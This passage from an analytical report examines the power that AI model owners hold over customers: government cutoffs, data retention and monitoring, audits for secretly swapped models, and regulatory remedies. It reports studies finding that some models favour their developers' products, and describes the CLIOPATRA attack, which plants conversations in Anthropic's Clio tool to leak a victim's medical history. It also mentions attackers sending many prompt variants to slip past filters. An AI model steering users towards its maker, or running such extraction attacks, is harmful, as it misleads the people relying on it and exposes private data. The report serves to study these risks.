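The government could cut off access to Fable 5 with an order to one company, without having to find any users, because every request passed through servers run by Anthropic or its cloud partners. Central hosting lets an owner shut off access to its system, and a government with authority over the owner can order it to do so. Farrell and Newman's chokepoint effect works here through a private company, which built the chokepoint for its own business.

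This matters most to customers abroad, since the leading sellers of model access and the largest owners of compute are American. Allianz, a German insurer, is developing claims agents with Anthropic. There is no evidence that these agents ran on Fable 5 in June, but if they had, Allianz would have lost them because of a decision by a government that most of its managers and policyholders cannot vote for. A contract under Irish law would have made little difference, because Anthropic would still have had to obey the American order.

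#### If the model had been open

Suppose Anthropic had released Fable 5's weights on 9 June and Calder had downloaded them the next day. The order of 12 June could have made Anthropic close its own service and take down the official download page, but Calder's copy would still have worked. To stop people using such copies, the government would have had to outlaw their use and then find those who broke the law. It would have had little power over a user in Germany.

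It might still have reached many of them by ordering the American hyperscalers, whose machines they rent, to stop running a particular model for foreigners. A foreign insurer would be safe from such an order only if it had both the model's weights and enough machines outside American control.

The Pentagon's designation would have worked differently on an open model, because it restricts what the military and its suppliers may use. The Department can tell a contractor not to use a model for military work whether the contractor rents it or has downloaded it. But it would have had less reason to do so, because with the weights it could retrain the model to remove limits it disliked and keep using it even if the developer objected. Anthropic's two bans would have become licence conditions, which are hard to enforce, especially against a military.

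Open weights also have a serious drawback in a case like June's. Anthropic could apply its new filter to every user of Fable 5 at once, but nobody can add a filter to thousands of copies of an open model on other people's machines. If the Amazon researchers had found a way to unlock something really dangerous, the switch, which an open model lacks, would have been very valuable.

### Who should have the last word?

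The case for public authority starts with accountability, because voters can replace a president but not the co-founders who control most votes at Anthropic. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, quotes the D.C. Circuit's majority as saying that the President and the Secretary of War must decide how to balance the risks. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects that a supplier of critical AI creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful military uses. This worry is reasonable because a commander should not have to discover during an operation that a supplier interprets the contract differently.

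However, the government can avoid that danger by buying from someone else. Lin stressed that the Department was free to choose its supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it move to another one. The designation went further by penalising Anthropic for the terms it offered. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's argument that the majority's reading gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. Anthropic is an interested party, but Henderson reached a similar conclusion. If any enforceable restriction can get a company labelled a security risk, other developers will hesitate to include one in their terms.

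According to the radio station WFMD, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that the Department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, the bans would have restricted the Department little in practice, and it objected mainly to a company having a say. Anthropic answers that the law may permit surveillance that nobody could carry out before AI, such as combining millions of individually legal records, so a promise to obey the law may not prevent it.

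A private company cannot reliably fill that gap. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. When several developers can do the same work, one developer's refusal mostly changes who gets the contract. A law against the two uses would bind every developer and the government.

Foreign customers had no say in the decision to impose the export controls or in the talks that ended them. The best protection for an insurer in Munich, for example, is a second model that it has tested on its own claims and can run on machines outside American control.

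## Usage data and audits: what owners can see and what customers can check

When Calder Mutual sends a claim to a rented model, the model's owner receives the whole file and Calder's instructions on what looks suspicious. Calder gets back an answer and can't see how the owner produced it. The contract limits what the owner may do with the file, but Calder has few ways to check whether the owner complies.

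### From request to storage

Calder's software encrypts the request before sending it, but the owner has to decrypt it for the model to process it. Automated filters check for signs of misuse, and most owners then keep a copy for some weeks in case they need to investigate. OpenAI calls these copies abuse monitoring logs, and they can contain prompts, answers and the filters' results.

How long an owner keeps usage data depends on the service. The table draws on OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*, and Google's *Abuse monitoring* and its published rules for cloud customers.

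| Service | Ordinary requests | Exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's API | Up to 30 days | Longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs the data to prevent harm |
| Anthropic's API | Up to 30 days | Flagged content for up to 2 years, and the filters' scores for up to 7 |
| Google's Gemini API | 55 days | Staff may read flagged content |
| Gemini through Google Cloud | Usually no abuse log | Suspicious prompts for up to 90 days, unless the customer has a master agreement |

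At 2,000 claims a day, a 30-day log would hold about 60,000 of Calder's claims at any time. If Anthropic's filters wrongly flagged one claim in 200, another 7,300 flagged claims could build up over two years.

The three companies need permission to train on a paying business customer's data. Where the contract allows it, Anthropic may anonymise that data for research or statistics and keep it longer.

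OpenAI separates customer content from "system data", which includes billing records, usage statistics and structured output schemas. A schema lists the fields a customer wants the model to fill in. If Calder's schema has a field for how far a roofer's invoice exceeds the local average, the field's name alone would reveal part of Calder's method for catching padded invoices.

Owners also store whatever data a feature needs to work. OpenAI keeps uploaded files and some agent data until the customer deletes them, and Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes the same arrangement for transcripts of agents that Anthropic hosts. A customer that sends one claim at a time therefore leaves less data with the owner than one that runs its whole claims procedure on the owner's agent platform. Such a platform is also harder to leave, so owners tend to have the most data on their most dependent customers.

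### What zero data retention means

Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the owner does not store their requests after processing them. OpenAI and Anthropic offer this only to customers they approve.

Zero data retention has exceptions. Anthropic still keeps the filters' results and may keep flagged content for up to two years. Its arrangement doesn't cover stored files, batches of requests or hosted agents. OpenAI keeps images that may show child sexual abuse, and it can hold technical data derived from prompts for up to 24 hours to speed up later requests. According to Google's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*, when a customer's model uses Google Search, Google stores the queries for up to three days and the customer cannot turn this off. Google offers another search tool for customers who need zero retention.

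OpenAI also reserves the right to withdraw the protection from particular models for specific customers after notifying them in writing, and in some of these cases its staff may read flagged content. Calder would therefore be unwise to promise its policyholders that no AI company will ever store their medical reports.

Even when the arrangement works as described, the owner's machines read every request. The owner can't look up one of Calder's claims a month later, but it can still count Calder's requests.

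### Fable 5 and the 30-day rule

Anthropic stopped offering zero data retention for its strongest models when it released Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the company keeps prompts and answers for 30 days, even when customers reach the models through another company's cloud. It does this because some attacks only show up across many requests. For example, an attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, none of which looks alarming on its own, hoping one will work.

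Anthropic's employees cannot read these conversations by default. A small group of approved reviewers can read them through a controlled process, for example after the filters flag something. A log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access.

Microsoft sells access to Fable 5 through its cloud but reportedly restricted its own employees' use of the model within two days. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Restricts Claude Fable 5 Access Amid AI Safety Review* (2026) reports that Microsoft's lawyers were reviewing Anthropic's data retention rule. The Free Press Journal's *Microsoft tells employees to avoid Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* reports that the block applied to the internal version of GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's coding assistant. Older Claude models stayed available because zero retention still covered them. Windows Central's *Anthropic's new data retention policies cause Microsoft to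 temporarily ban its employees* reports that Microsoft worried that a rival could see customer data or corporate details during an investigation.

Anthropic had promised to use the data only for safety. Microsoft knows the business well and competes with Anthropic in some areas, so its caution suggests that such a promise is not enough to reassure a careful customer.

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) quotes an August risk report in which Anthropic predicted that its decision to require data logs would be unpopular and create "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. As with the pause on new releases, Anthropic's willingness to lose sales is some evidence that its safety motive was sincere.

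OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (19 August 2026) announced a system called Private Safety Processing. Customers keep the content on machines they control, and automated software looks for patterns across related requests. If the software finds a problem, OpenAI learns only its type and severity. The customer gets the full alert and can choose to share more, for instance to appeal against a suspension.

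Anthropic then announced a similar system in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Customers can store the logs in their own cloud accounts under their encryption keys, and alerts go to their staff. Until the system is ready, eligible customers may use the Fable models with zero retention. The current version of Anthropic's *Covered Models* extends this offer to Fable 5.2, but Anthropic may change or withdraw it.

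Within about three months, competition therefore seems to have limited an owner's power to observe. Large customers had the most influence on the result. Anthropic says it worked with more than 100 companies, and its talks included every American bank classed as globally systemically important. Calder can apply for special approval, but without it Calder must follow Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace* and accept the 30-day rule before using these models.

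#### A second observer

When a customer buys a model through a cloud company, that company may also see the customer's data. Google Cloud logs all prompts and responses for Claude Fable and for several OpenAI models, including GPT Astra, for up to 30 days. Authorised Google employees may read prompts that filters flag. Google competes with both developers, so a competitor's staff may see some of what those developers' customers send. Google limits the logs to abuse monitoring and bans training on them, and some customers can get an exemption if the model's developer agrees.

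### Safety and commercial value

Monitoring also protects customers. Anthropic reports cases in which criminals stole a business's login details and used its account. If someone did this to Calder, the criminal's requests would arrive under Calder's name, and Calder might learn of the theft only when Anthropic suspended the account. Software that compares several weeks of activity is more likely to detect that an insurer's account is suddenly being used to write hacking tools.

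An owner can also use the same comparison commercially, to see which customers are growing and which tasks they have automated. The comparison can expose distillation too. Anthropic connected thousands of fraudulent accounts with three Chinese developers, which it could hardly have done by looking at one request at a time.

If the two new systems work, owners can get most of the safety benefit without giving their staff access to customers' files, and they have less of a safety reason to hold those files at all. However, an attack spread across several customers could be harder to recognise when each customer holds its own logs.

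Customers also have to trust that the systems work as described. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* objected in August that nobody outside OpenAI could check the company's central claim until it published a technical paper. OpenAI's documentation now refers to such a paper. A paper lets experts examine the design, but Calder would still need independent confirmation that OpenAI runs the system as designed.

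### How Clio sorts conversations

Owners also analyse usage data to learn what people do with their models. Anthropic built a tool for this called Clio, short for "Claude insights and observations", which summarises large numbers of conversations without staff having to read each one. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of Clio's weaknesses, describes how it works:

1. A model reads each conversation and writes short descriptions of it, such as what the user wanted. Its instructions tell it to leave out personal details, so "check Mrs Novak's roof claim" might become "check a home insurance claim for inflated costs".
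2. Software puts similar descriptions into groups.
3. Clio drops groups with too few users or conversations, for instance fewer than 50.
4. A model writes a summary of each remaining group.
5. Another model checks the summaries for personal details and grades them from 1 to 5. A summary with names or places gets a 1, and one with only general information gets a 5.

The original version also arranges the groups into broader and narrower topics, so an analyst can start with "insurance" and work down to roof claims.

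The original paper, *Clio* (2024), warns that the stages might fail together. If the first model doesn't recognise that an unusual job title identifies someone, the last one may miss it too. *CLIOPATRA* describes an attack that exploits this kind of weakness. The attacker plants invented conversations that Clio is likely to group with the victim's, so that the victim's details end up in the summary. In tests with synthetic medical chats, an attacker who knew only the victim's basic demographics and one symptom recovered the medical history in 39 percent of cases. The attacker needs access to Clio's output, which Anthropic mostly keeps internal.

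For a business, the other risk that *Clio* mentions matters more. Grouped data can reveal something sensitive about a community without identifying any member, so Clio protects people's identities much better than companies' methods. Suppose several insurers have separately worked out that roofers who invoice within an hour of a storm tend to pad their bills. A summary of that check would contain no personal details and could pass every stage, but it would give the owner a trade secret.

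### What the published studies show

Anthropic publishes some of its results in the Anthropic Economic Index. The January 2026 edition used about a million conversations from Claude's consumer service and a million transcripts from its API, according to Business Data Solutions' *Anthropic Economic Index* (2026). Anthropic (2026) describes the API traffic as mostly business use. For each transcript, Claude estimated how long the task would have taken a person, how much education it required, how much the user delegated and whether the work succeeded. Claude was therefore grading its own work, which is a reason to treat the success rates with caution.

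An earlier edition, from September 2025, shows more clearly how business use differs from consumer use. Users handed over a task instead of working through it with Claude in 77 percent of API transcripts, compared with about half on the consumer service.

In the June 2026 edition, Anthropic (2026) now samples often enough to show how usage changes from hour to hour, and it reports API use separately from chats. The published figures combine many customers, but an owner can see the same pattern for one account. If Calder's requests tripled on the morning after a hailstorm, its AI supplier would know about the coming losses before Calder's shareholders did.

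OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* describes the company's largest published study, an analysis of 1.5 million consumer conversations carried out with the Harvard economist David Deming when ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users. About 30 percent of use was for work, and people asked for help with writing much more often than with programming. ITPro's *OpenAI just revealed what people really use ChatGPT for* says the study left out the Enterprise, Business and Education plans, so it probably understates use for work.

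OpenAI has published less about businesses. Its first report on them, in December 2025, used combined data from a million business customers (LeadDev, *OpenAI report*, 2025). It found that the gap between heavy and light users was widening, and that workers in the top 5 percent sent six times as many messages as the typical worker. OpenAI has since started releasing regular statistics. The latest, in *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work*, run to June 2026 and include the share of messages from users aged 35 and over in 111 countries.

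These studies are useful, and no outsider could have produced them. But the owners choose the questions, the categories and the customers to include. A consumer group that wanted to know how often insurers use AI to draft refusals could not search the transcripts itself. It would have to persuade a developer to do it, and the developer might not want to embarrass its customers.

### Do owners use the data to compete with customers?

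There seems to be no public evidence that an AI developer has used customers' data to decide which of their markets to enter, although developers have entered those markets. Anthropic sold models to Cursor and then launched its own coding tool, and it is now building claims agents with Allianz. Anthropic did not need private data to see that programmers would pay for AI, because anyone could see that by 2025.

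Such evidence would also be hard to find, because an owner would not have to read or train on a single insurance claim. Billing records showing that insurers had doubled their spending in a year might be enough to justify a claims product. Zero data retention and promises about training would not prevent the owner from using billing records this way.

#### Amazon and its sellers

The closest measured precedent comes from online retail. Amazon runs a marketplace for independent sellers and also sells goods there. *Competing with Complementors* (Zhu and Liu, 2018) examined more than 160,000 products that only independent sellers offered in June 2013. Ten months later, Amazon had started selling about 3 percent of them.

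Amazon tended to choose products that were selling well and had good reviews, and was less likely to choose products that needed a lot of work from the seller. Zhu and Liu compared the products Amazon had started to sell with similar ones it had not. After Amazon entered, shipping became cheaper for customers and demand rose, but the affected sellers became less inclined to expand on Amazon.

Amazon entered three percent of the products, and at that pace it would enter about 17 percent within five years. It would enter a larger share of the successful ones, so the average understates the risk to a seller whose product does well.

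The study does not show that Amazon used private data, because sales ranks and reviews were visible to everyone. Stronger evidence came from a Wall Street Journal article, *Amazon Scooped Up Data From Its Own Sellers to Launch Competing Products* (Mattioli, 2020), which reported that Amazon employees had used data on individual sellers to develop the company's own brands. Amazon said its policies prohibited this.

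AI developers have the same incentive, since they can also see which customers' products are succeeding. Their private information may be even more valuable than Amazon's, because nobody publishes a ranking of claims procedures comparable to Amazon's sales rank. Customers who fear that a developer will enter their market may also invest less, as the theory of ownership predicts.

Entering the market is much harder for an AI developer, though. Amazon could often buy the same product from the same manufacturer and list it within days. To replace Calder, a developer would need capital, licences and people who understand insurance. A company that sells claims software is in more danger, particularly if its product adds little to the model. Zhu and Liu's finding about effort suggests that Calder's knowledge of local roofers gives it some protection, at least while the developer can't learn it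 from the claims files.

#### Layers of data

In *Layered Data, Layered Power*, Radsch (2026) argues that competition authorities miss the danger because they look at one market at a time. Radsch works at the Open Markets Institute, an American group that campaigns against monopolies. She divides the data behind AI into four kinds: what a company collects from its own products, what it licenses, what it takes from the public web and what its models generate. Each kind makes the others more valuable. Google, for example, has 15 products with more than 500 million users each and can use data from one to improve AI in another.

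Radsch thinks that holding data matters less than setting the rules for its future use. She gives the example of website owners who want to keep their work out of Google's AI products but fear losing their place in its search results.

Most of her examples involve consumers and publishers, who have little say over the terms, whereas business customers have contracts that limit training. She also acknowledges that exclusive data deals are extremely rare and that some scholars expect rivals to find substitutes for most data. Her point about rules fits business customers better. Anthropic published a new policy that changed what data it could keep from users of its best models, and even the customers who got an exception had to negotiate for it.

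### Can a customer tell whether the model has changed?

An owner could save money by secretly replacing a model with a cheaper one. To detect this, an auditor has to compare many answers and judge whether they come from the same model. A customer can't tell by asking the same question twice, because a model's output is partly random and its answers vary even when nothing has been replaced.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) worked out a way to do this in *Model Equality Testing*. The auditor runs a trusted copy of an open-weight model, sends the same prompts to a company that claims to offer that model, and calculates

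MMD² = similarity within the copy's answers + similarity within the API's answers − 2 × similarity between the two sets

MMD stands for maximum mean discrepancy, and each similarity is an average over pairs of answers. If the average is 0.60 both within each set and between the two sets, the result is zero. If the average between the sets is 0.55 instead, the result is 0.10, and the auditor then checks whether chance could explain a difference of that size.

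The best version of the test had a median detection rate of 77.4 percent across various changes to the models, using an average of only ten answers per prompt. Gao and colleagues tried it on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in summer 2024, and 11 of them gave answers that differed from those of Meta's original. At a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, chance would explain only one or two. A service may compress a model to save memory or use slightly different settings, so a difference doesn't prove fraud, and the answers may be just as good.

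#### Harder cases

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested several auditing methods against less obvious model substitutions. Methods that look only at the output text struggled when a service compressed the model or replaced it for only some requests.

Partial replacement is much harder to detect. If a cheaper model answers one request in ten, MMD falls to a tenth of its value under full replacement and MMD² to a hundredth, so by the formula the auditor needs roughly 100 times as many answers. Targeted changes are even harder to detect, and an audit using ordinary questions would probably have missed the hidden limits in Fable 5.

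Nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has a trusted copy of their closed models, so customers can only compare a closed model with its own past behaviour. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to do this when the API reveals how likely the model was to choose each token. The method requests a single token at a time and could detect a change as small as one step of fine-tuning, at about a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods.

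Many closed models don't reveal these probabilities. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) therefore look for prompts where two answers are almost equally likely, so that a small change in the model switches its answer. The method needs only the model's text output and costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable ones. It works best on models that answer without reasoning at length first.

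Such tests would show Calder that something had changed, but not whether decisions on its claims had become less accurate. To check that, it could regularly run a set of old claims with known answers through the model. Suppose the model's accuracy drops from 92 to 89 percent, which means 60 more wrong decisions a day. Two separate samples of 500 test claims could easily differ by 3 points by chance, but with 2,000 claims in each, a gap that large would be very unlikely unless the model had become worse. Calder should also vary the claims, because an owner that keeps logs for 30 days could recognise a test repeated every week.

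#### When a reseller lies

The worst results so far come from unofficial resellers. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) examined services that claim to sell access to leading closed models, often to users in countries that the developers don't serve. They found 17 such services mentioned in 187 academic papers and audited three in detail. In about 46 percent of identification tests, the result didn't match the advertised model.

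Calder would presumably buy from a reputable company. But if it bought a finished claims service, it would also rely on the vendor to say which model was running, and it might not have direct access to that model to test it.

### Do models favour their owners?

An owner could also benefit if its model recommended the owner's products. Besanson's theory predicts that owners of AI assistants have a reason to steer users this way. Two sets of experiments suggest that some models do favour their owners.

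*DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts to test models from five companies for manipulative behaviour. Some of the prompts invite the model to compare its developer's products with others. Kran and colleagues conclude that some models are explicitly designed to favour their developers' products. The answers show favouritism, but they do not establish that developers intended it, because a model could also pick it up from training text that happens to praise its developer.

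*Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cikara and Banaji, 2025) reports experiments that help explain why models favour themselves and their makers. Across about 20,000 queries, four widely used models linked positive words with their own names, companies and chief executives far more often than with those of competitors. The preference disappeared when the researchers used the API, apparently because models accessed that way often couldn't identify themselves. When the researchers told a model that it was a competitor's, it began to favour the competitor. The bias also affected more practical tasks, such as judging proposals for security software.

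This is fairly good news for a firm that uses a plain API, since its claims agents may not be told whose model they run on. The risk is greater with a finished assistant, because its owner usually tells it its name and maker. If Calder asked such an assistant whether to replace its claims software, Calder could first submit the proposals without the suppliers' names, then add the names and check whether the ranking changed.

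## Regulators' inquiries and proposed limits on owners

Calder Mutual can test a rented model's answers, but it cannot read the developer's contract with its cloud company, or the memos in which the two companies' managers discuss customers. Regulators can demand these documents. American and British authorities have used this power on several of the companies Calder depends on, though so far their inquiries have produced much more information than change.

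### What a regulator can read

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, can order companies to answer questions and hand over documents even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies had to supply every agreement behind three partnerships among them, including side letters, and whatever their senior managers had written about exclusive deals, pricing and competition.

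The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) presents the results and shows why it is useful to compel companies to produce documents. At least one company had said publicly that its investment in a developer was separate from the developer's promise to buy its cloud services, but internal documents suggested that several of the companies saw the two as linked. One cloud company listed the chance of a large cloud commitment first among its reasons for the partnership.

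The FTC blacked out names and whole passages in this evidence to protect trade secrets, so readers often can't tell which company wrote what. It also questioned only the partners, not customers like Calder.

### Three partnerships

Much of the money invested in developers came back to the investors. By January 2025 Amazon had invested 8 billion dollars in Anthropic, which had promised to spend at least 4 billion on Amazon's cloud. Google had invested 2.55 billion and secured a spending commitment of at least 3 billion. One cloud company wrote that it would recover the cost of the machines even if its partner ran out of money, because it could rent them to others or use them itself.

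The contracts also gave cloud companies equal treatment that smaller buyers can't get. In at least one partnership, the developer could not release a new model on its own before launching it on its partner's cloud. It also could not offer substantially better models through its own API to attract customers.

Some cloud companies learned a great deal about the business of the AI developers they partnered with. At least one saw how many customers used its partner's API and how revenue changed each week. At least one planned to train its own models on its partner's outputs, although the developers' standard terms forbid other customers to train competing models this way. Cloud companies that resell many developers' models can also see which ones are popular, and at least one used this information in business decisions. This is the closest thing to public evidence that owners of AI infrastructure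 use customers' activity commercially, but the customers here were AI developers, and the FTC did not show that anyone had copied a product.

Changing cloud providers was slow even for a frontier developer. In July 2019, OpenAI agreed to move to Microsoft's cloud, and it was apparently still moving 17 months later.

The staff did not decide whether the partnerships harmed competition, but they listed ways the partnerships might do so. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, supported publishing the facts but objected to that list as speculation from a quick study of five companies, and advised readers to skip it. His objection is fair for the industry in general, but the contract terms are facts regardless of their effects.

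These facts also soon went out of date. Four days after the FTC published the report, Microsoft announced that it was giving up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing power in return for a right of first refusal. Ferguson had become the FTC's chairman the day before Microsoft's announcement. The report placed no duties on any of the companies.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) looked first at AI models. In 2024 it counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few large technology companies to AI developers, and warned that these could let the companies control what competitors need. It then examined several of the deals but blocked none. In March 2025, for example, it decided that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not fall under the merger rules because Microsoft had not gained control of OpenAI.

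The CMA's inquiry into cloud computing went further, and after almost 22 months its *Summary of final decision* (2025) concluded that competition was not working well. Data Centre Review's *AWS, Microsoft to face competition probe* (2025) reports that Amazon and Microsoft each had 30 to 40 percent of British spending on cloud services, which came to £10.5 billion in 2024. Fewer than 1 percent of customers changed supplier in a year. TechRadar's *UK looks to stop "harmful" cloud domination by AWS, Microsoft* lists the CMA's explanations, including incompatible systems, a shortage of skills and egress fees, which cloud companies charge for moving data out. A low switching rate could also mean that customers are content, so the fees and technical barriers are better evidence of a problem than the rate alone.

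The inquiry imposed no remedies, as Steptoe's *UK Competition and Markets Authority accepts voluntary commitments* notes. It recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let the CMA write rules for each company's conduct. In March 2026 the CMA decided not to prioritise this for cloud services, after the two companies agreed to lower egress fees for British customers and make their systems work better with others. The CMA's *Actions on cloud and business software* defends such agreements as faster than formal action, which remains available. The law firm Macfarlanes, in *CMA decision to shelve cloud services SMS investigations raises questions* (2026), asked whether the CMA was underusing its new powers. By October the CMA thought the companies could do more, and in November it began collecting evidence on two technical barriers to using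 several clouds, according to its *Business software and cloud services* (2026).

The CMA opened a formal investigation into Microsoft's business software, including Windows, Word, Teams and the AI assistant Copilot. The CMA's *Proposed decision* (2026), published on 16 October, would give Microsoft strategic market status in business software, and the final decision is due by 13 February 2027. EconoTimes' *CMA Publishes Microsoft Software Review Responses Ahead of 2027 Decision* (2026) reports that rules could follow on cloud licensing, AI features and how well competitors' products connect. If Calder worked in Britain, such rules could help it use another company's AI assistant inside Word and Excel.

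ITIF, an American technology think tank, objects in its *Comments to CMA Regarding Its Strategic Market Status Investigation* (2026) that a decision about business software cannot justify remedies for the cloud market. This objection seems right for egress fees but is less convincing for the price Microsoft charges to run its software on a competitor's cloud, because that price is a term of the software licence.

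The European Commission also examined generative AI in 2024, and identified compute, cloud services, data and routes to customers as places where owners could shut out competitors or lock customers in, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (Marciniak, 2026). In November 2025 the Commission began investigating whether Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services should count as "gatekeepers" under the Digital Markets Act, which places special duties on the largest platforms. It aimed to finish in about a year. Unlike the other two authorities, the Commission already had a law in force that gives cloud customers a right to leave their provider.

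### Limits on owners and where they stand

| Measure | Power it mainly limits | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Right to switch | Raising prices | In force in the EU; voluntary steps in Britain |
| Duty to serve customers equally | Refusing or degrading service; setting conditions | Long used for railways and telephones; only proposed for AI models |
| Separating models from applications | Refusing or degrading service | Used in other industries; tried nowhere for AI models |
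| Public or shared compute | Raising prices; refusing service | Running on a small scale, mostly for research and start-ups |
| Limits on using customers' data | Observing use | In force for designated platforms in the EU; mostly a matter of contract for AI models |

### A right to switch

The EU's Data Act entered into force on 11 January 2024, and most of its rules have applied since 12 September 2025. Customers of a cloud or similar online service need to give at most two months' notice before they start to switch, and the old supplier then normally has 30 days to complete the move. Suppliers may charge no more than their own costs for switching until 12 January 2027 and nothing after that. The Act's broad definition of covered services probably includes a model API, though no leading court ruling has settled this.

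Suppliers don't necessarily extend such rights to customers outside the EU. IBM told the CMA that it would charge departing EU customers only the cost of moving their data out, and later nothing, but the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes* records that British customers would not get the at-cost rate.

#### What Calder could take with it

Suppose Calder did its business in Germany and had built its claims procedure on one developer's agent platform.

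| What Calder relies on | What the right gives it | What it still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Claims files and past answers | A copy, free from January 2027 | Load them into the new system |
| Prompts | A copy, if it has not kept one | Rewrite and test them for the new model |
| Agent tools | Its own data and settings | Rebuild the tools on another platform |
| Fine-tuned model | Its training examples, but probably not the weights | Train another model |
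| Staff who know the model's habits | Nothing | Retrain them |

Calder handles 730,000 claims a year. At 20 megabytes each, a year's files total 14,600 gigabytes. If the supplier charged 9 cents per gigabyte to move them, the right to free switching would save Calder about 1,300 dollars. Adapting the prompts and tools would cost 120,000 dollars if it took five engineers six weeks at 4,000 dollars a week each. The right therefore removes about 1 percent of these switching costs, and the supplier can still exploit nearly all the rest when it sets its price. A company that stores huge video archives would save far more.

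The Act's definition of switching charges also excludes early termination penalties, so Calder could still owe the unspent part of a year's commitment.

A right to leave also does not oblige the supplier to keep serving anyone, and a copy of its past claims would not help Calder settle new ones. A rule requiring suppliers to give several months' notice before closing a business account would help it more. The rule would need exceptions for crime and security, and suppliers would pass on some of the cost to customers.

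The best objection to stronger switching rights is that they require common formats. Mobile customers can keep their numbers when they switch networks because a number works the same way on every network, but prompts do not work the same way in every model. A regulator that set a standard for agent tools now might also hold back better designs.

### A duty to serve everyone equally

Railways and telephone companies have long been common carriers, which must serve everyone on reasonable terms. In 1887 the US Congress banned railways from unjustly charging some shippers more than others for the same service. Besanson and Celani propose similar rules for AI, which they call Neutral Inference. An owner would have to give customers the same quality of service as its own products and disclose how its assistants choose between services. It would also have to offer access on fair, reasonable and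 non-discriminatory terms, a standard used in patent licensing. Besanson's working paper adds duties for owners of restricted models, who would have to be open about who gets access and disciplined about how the models move towards wider release.

A regulator could check part of this by sending identical requests from the owner's application and from a customer's account, then comparing the speed and the answers. In contracts the FTC found, developers have already promised large cloud partners equal treatment on new releases, which suggests they can meet at least some of these duties. Besanson estimates that intervention could be worth tens of billions of dollars a year, but that figure relies on the same rough calibration as the company rankings and deserves as little weight.

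A strict duty would have barred Anthropic from cutting off Windsurf over a possible purchase by OpenAI, and OpenAI from threatening to leave Cursor over its new owner. Calder would also have a legal argument if its developer opened an insurer and gave that insurer faster service than Calder. Prices would be harder to control, because a developer could charge Calder and its own insurer the same high fee, and the fee its own insurer paid would stay within the company.

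The most serious objection to making AI owners sell to everyone is that they sometimes ought to refuse. American railways must carry chlorine, though they would often rather not, and safety rules govern how they do it. But a railway knows what it is carrying, while an AI developer often can't tell whether a request to find software flaws comes from a defender or a thief. A duty to sell Mythos Preview to everyone in April 2026 would have given both a tool for finding those flaws.

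An exception for safety would solve that problem, but someone would have to decide which safety reasons are genuine. Anthropic's hidden limits on frontier research raised that question. A duty to disclose every restriction, with independent audits, would be a much smaller step than common carriage and easier to defend. It would have dealt with the secrecy without forcing Anthropic to help its competitors build models.

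### Splitting models from applications

A law could bar companies that supply AI models from selling applications that compete with those of their customers. The developer would then have no insurer of its own to favour, so in the foreclosure model it would no longer gain from weakening Calder.

In 1906 Congress banned railways from carrying most goods they had produced, because some owned coal mines and could favour their own coal over other producers'. But in 1909 the Supreme Court held that a railway could still carry coal from a mining company whose shares it owned, which left much of the problem in place. The 1984 break-up of the American telephone monopoly AT&T was more thorough. It separated local networks from long-distance service, and competition in long-distance calls grew.

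The boundary between an AI model and the applications built on it is less clear than the one between a railway and a mine. A coding assistant is an application, but writing and running code is also one of the main things customers want from the model itself. If a developer improved its model until it could settle simple claims without extra software, a regulator would have to decide whether the developer had launched a claims product.

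Separation would also give up savings. Marciniak writes in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026) that integration can lower the cost of doing business and make a service more coherent, but also harder to leave. In Xu and colleagues' model, both effects can be large. A strict split might make Anthropic's work with Allianz on claims agents illegal, although Allianz presumably wants that work done.

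Unbundling is a milder alternative. After a complaint by the messaging company Slack, Microsoft promised the European Commission in 2025 that it would sell its office software without Teams at a lower price. Macfarlanes suggests in *Getting down to business* (2026) that the CMA could use those commitments as a model. A similar commitment from an AI developer would let Calder buy the model without the developer's claims software, but the developer could still favour its own product.

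### Public and shared compute

Governments can also give customers an alternative to private suppliers. If Calder could run an open-weight model on publicly owned computers, a private supplier would have less power to charge Calder more or threaten to cut off its access.

Existing schemes have other purposes. The United States began a pilot in 2024 that gives researchers access to computing power and models, and the EU is building "AI factories" around its supercomputers for researchers and companies, especially smaller ones. Isambard-AI, a public supercomputer in Bristol, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was using roughly 300 times as much computing power at the end of 2025. Public machines this size can help universities check developers' claims, but they could not handle the daily work of a country's insurers.

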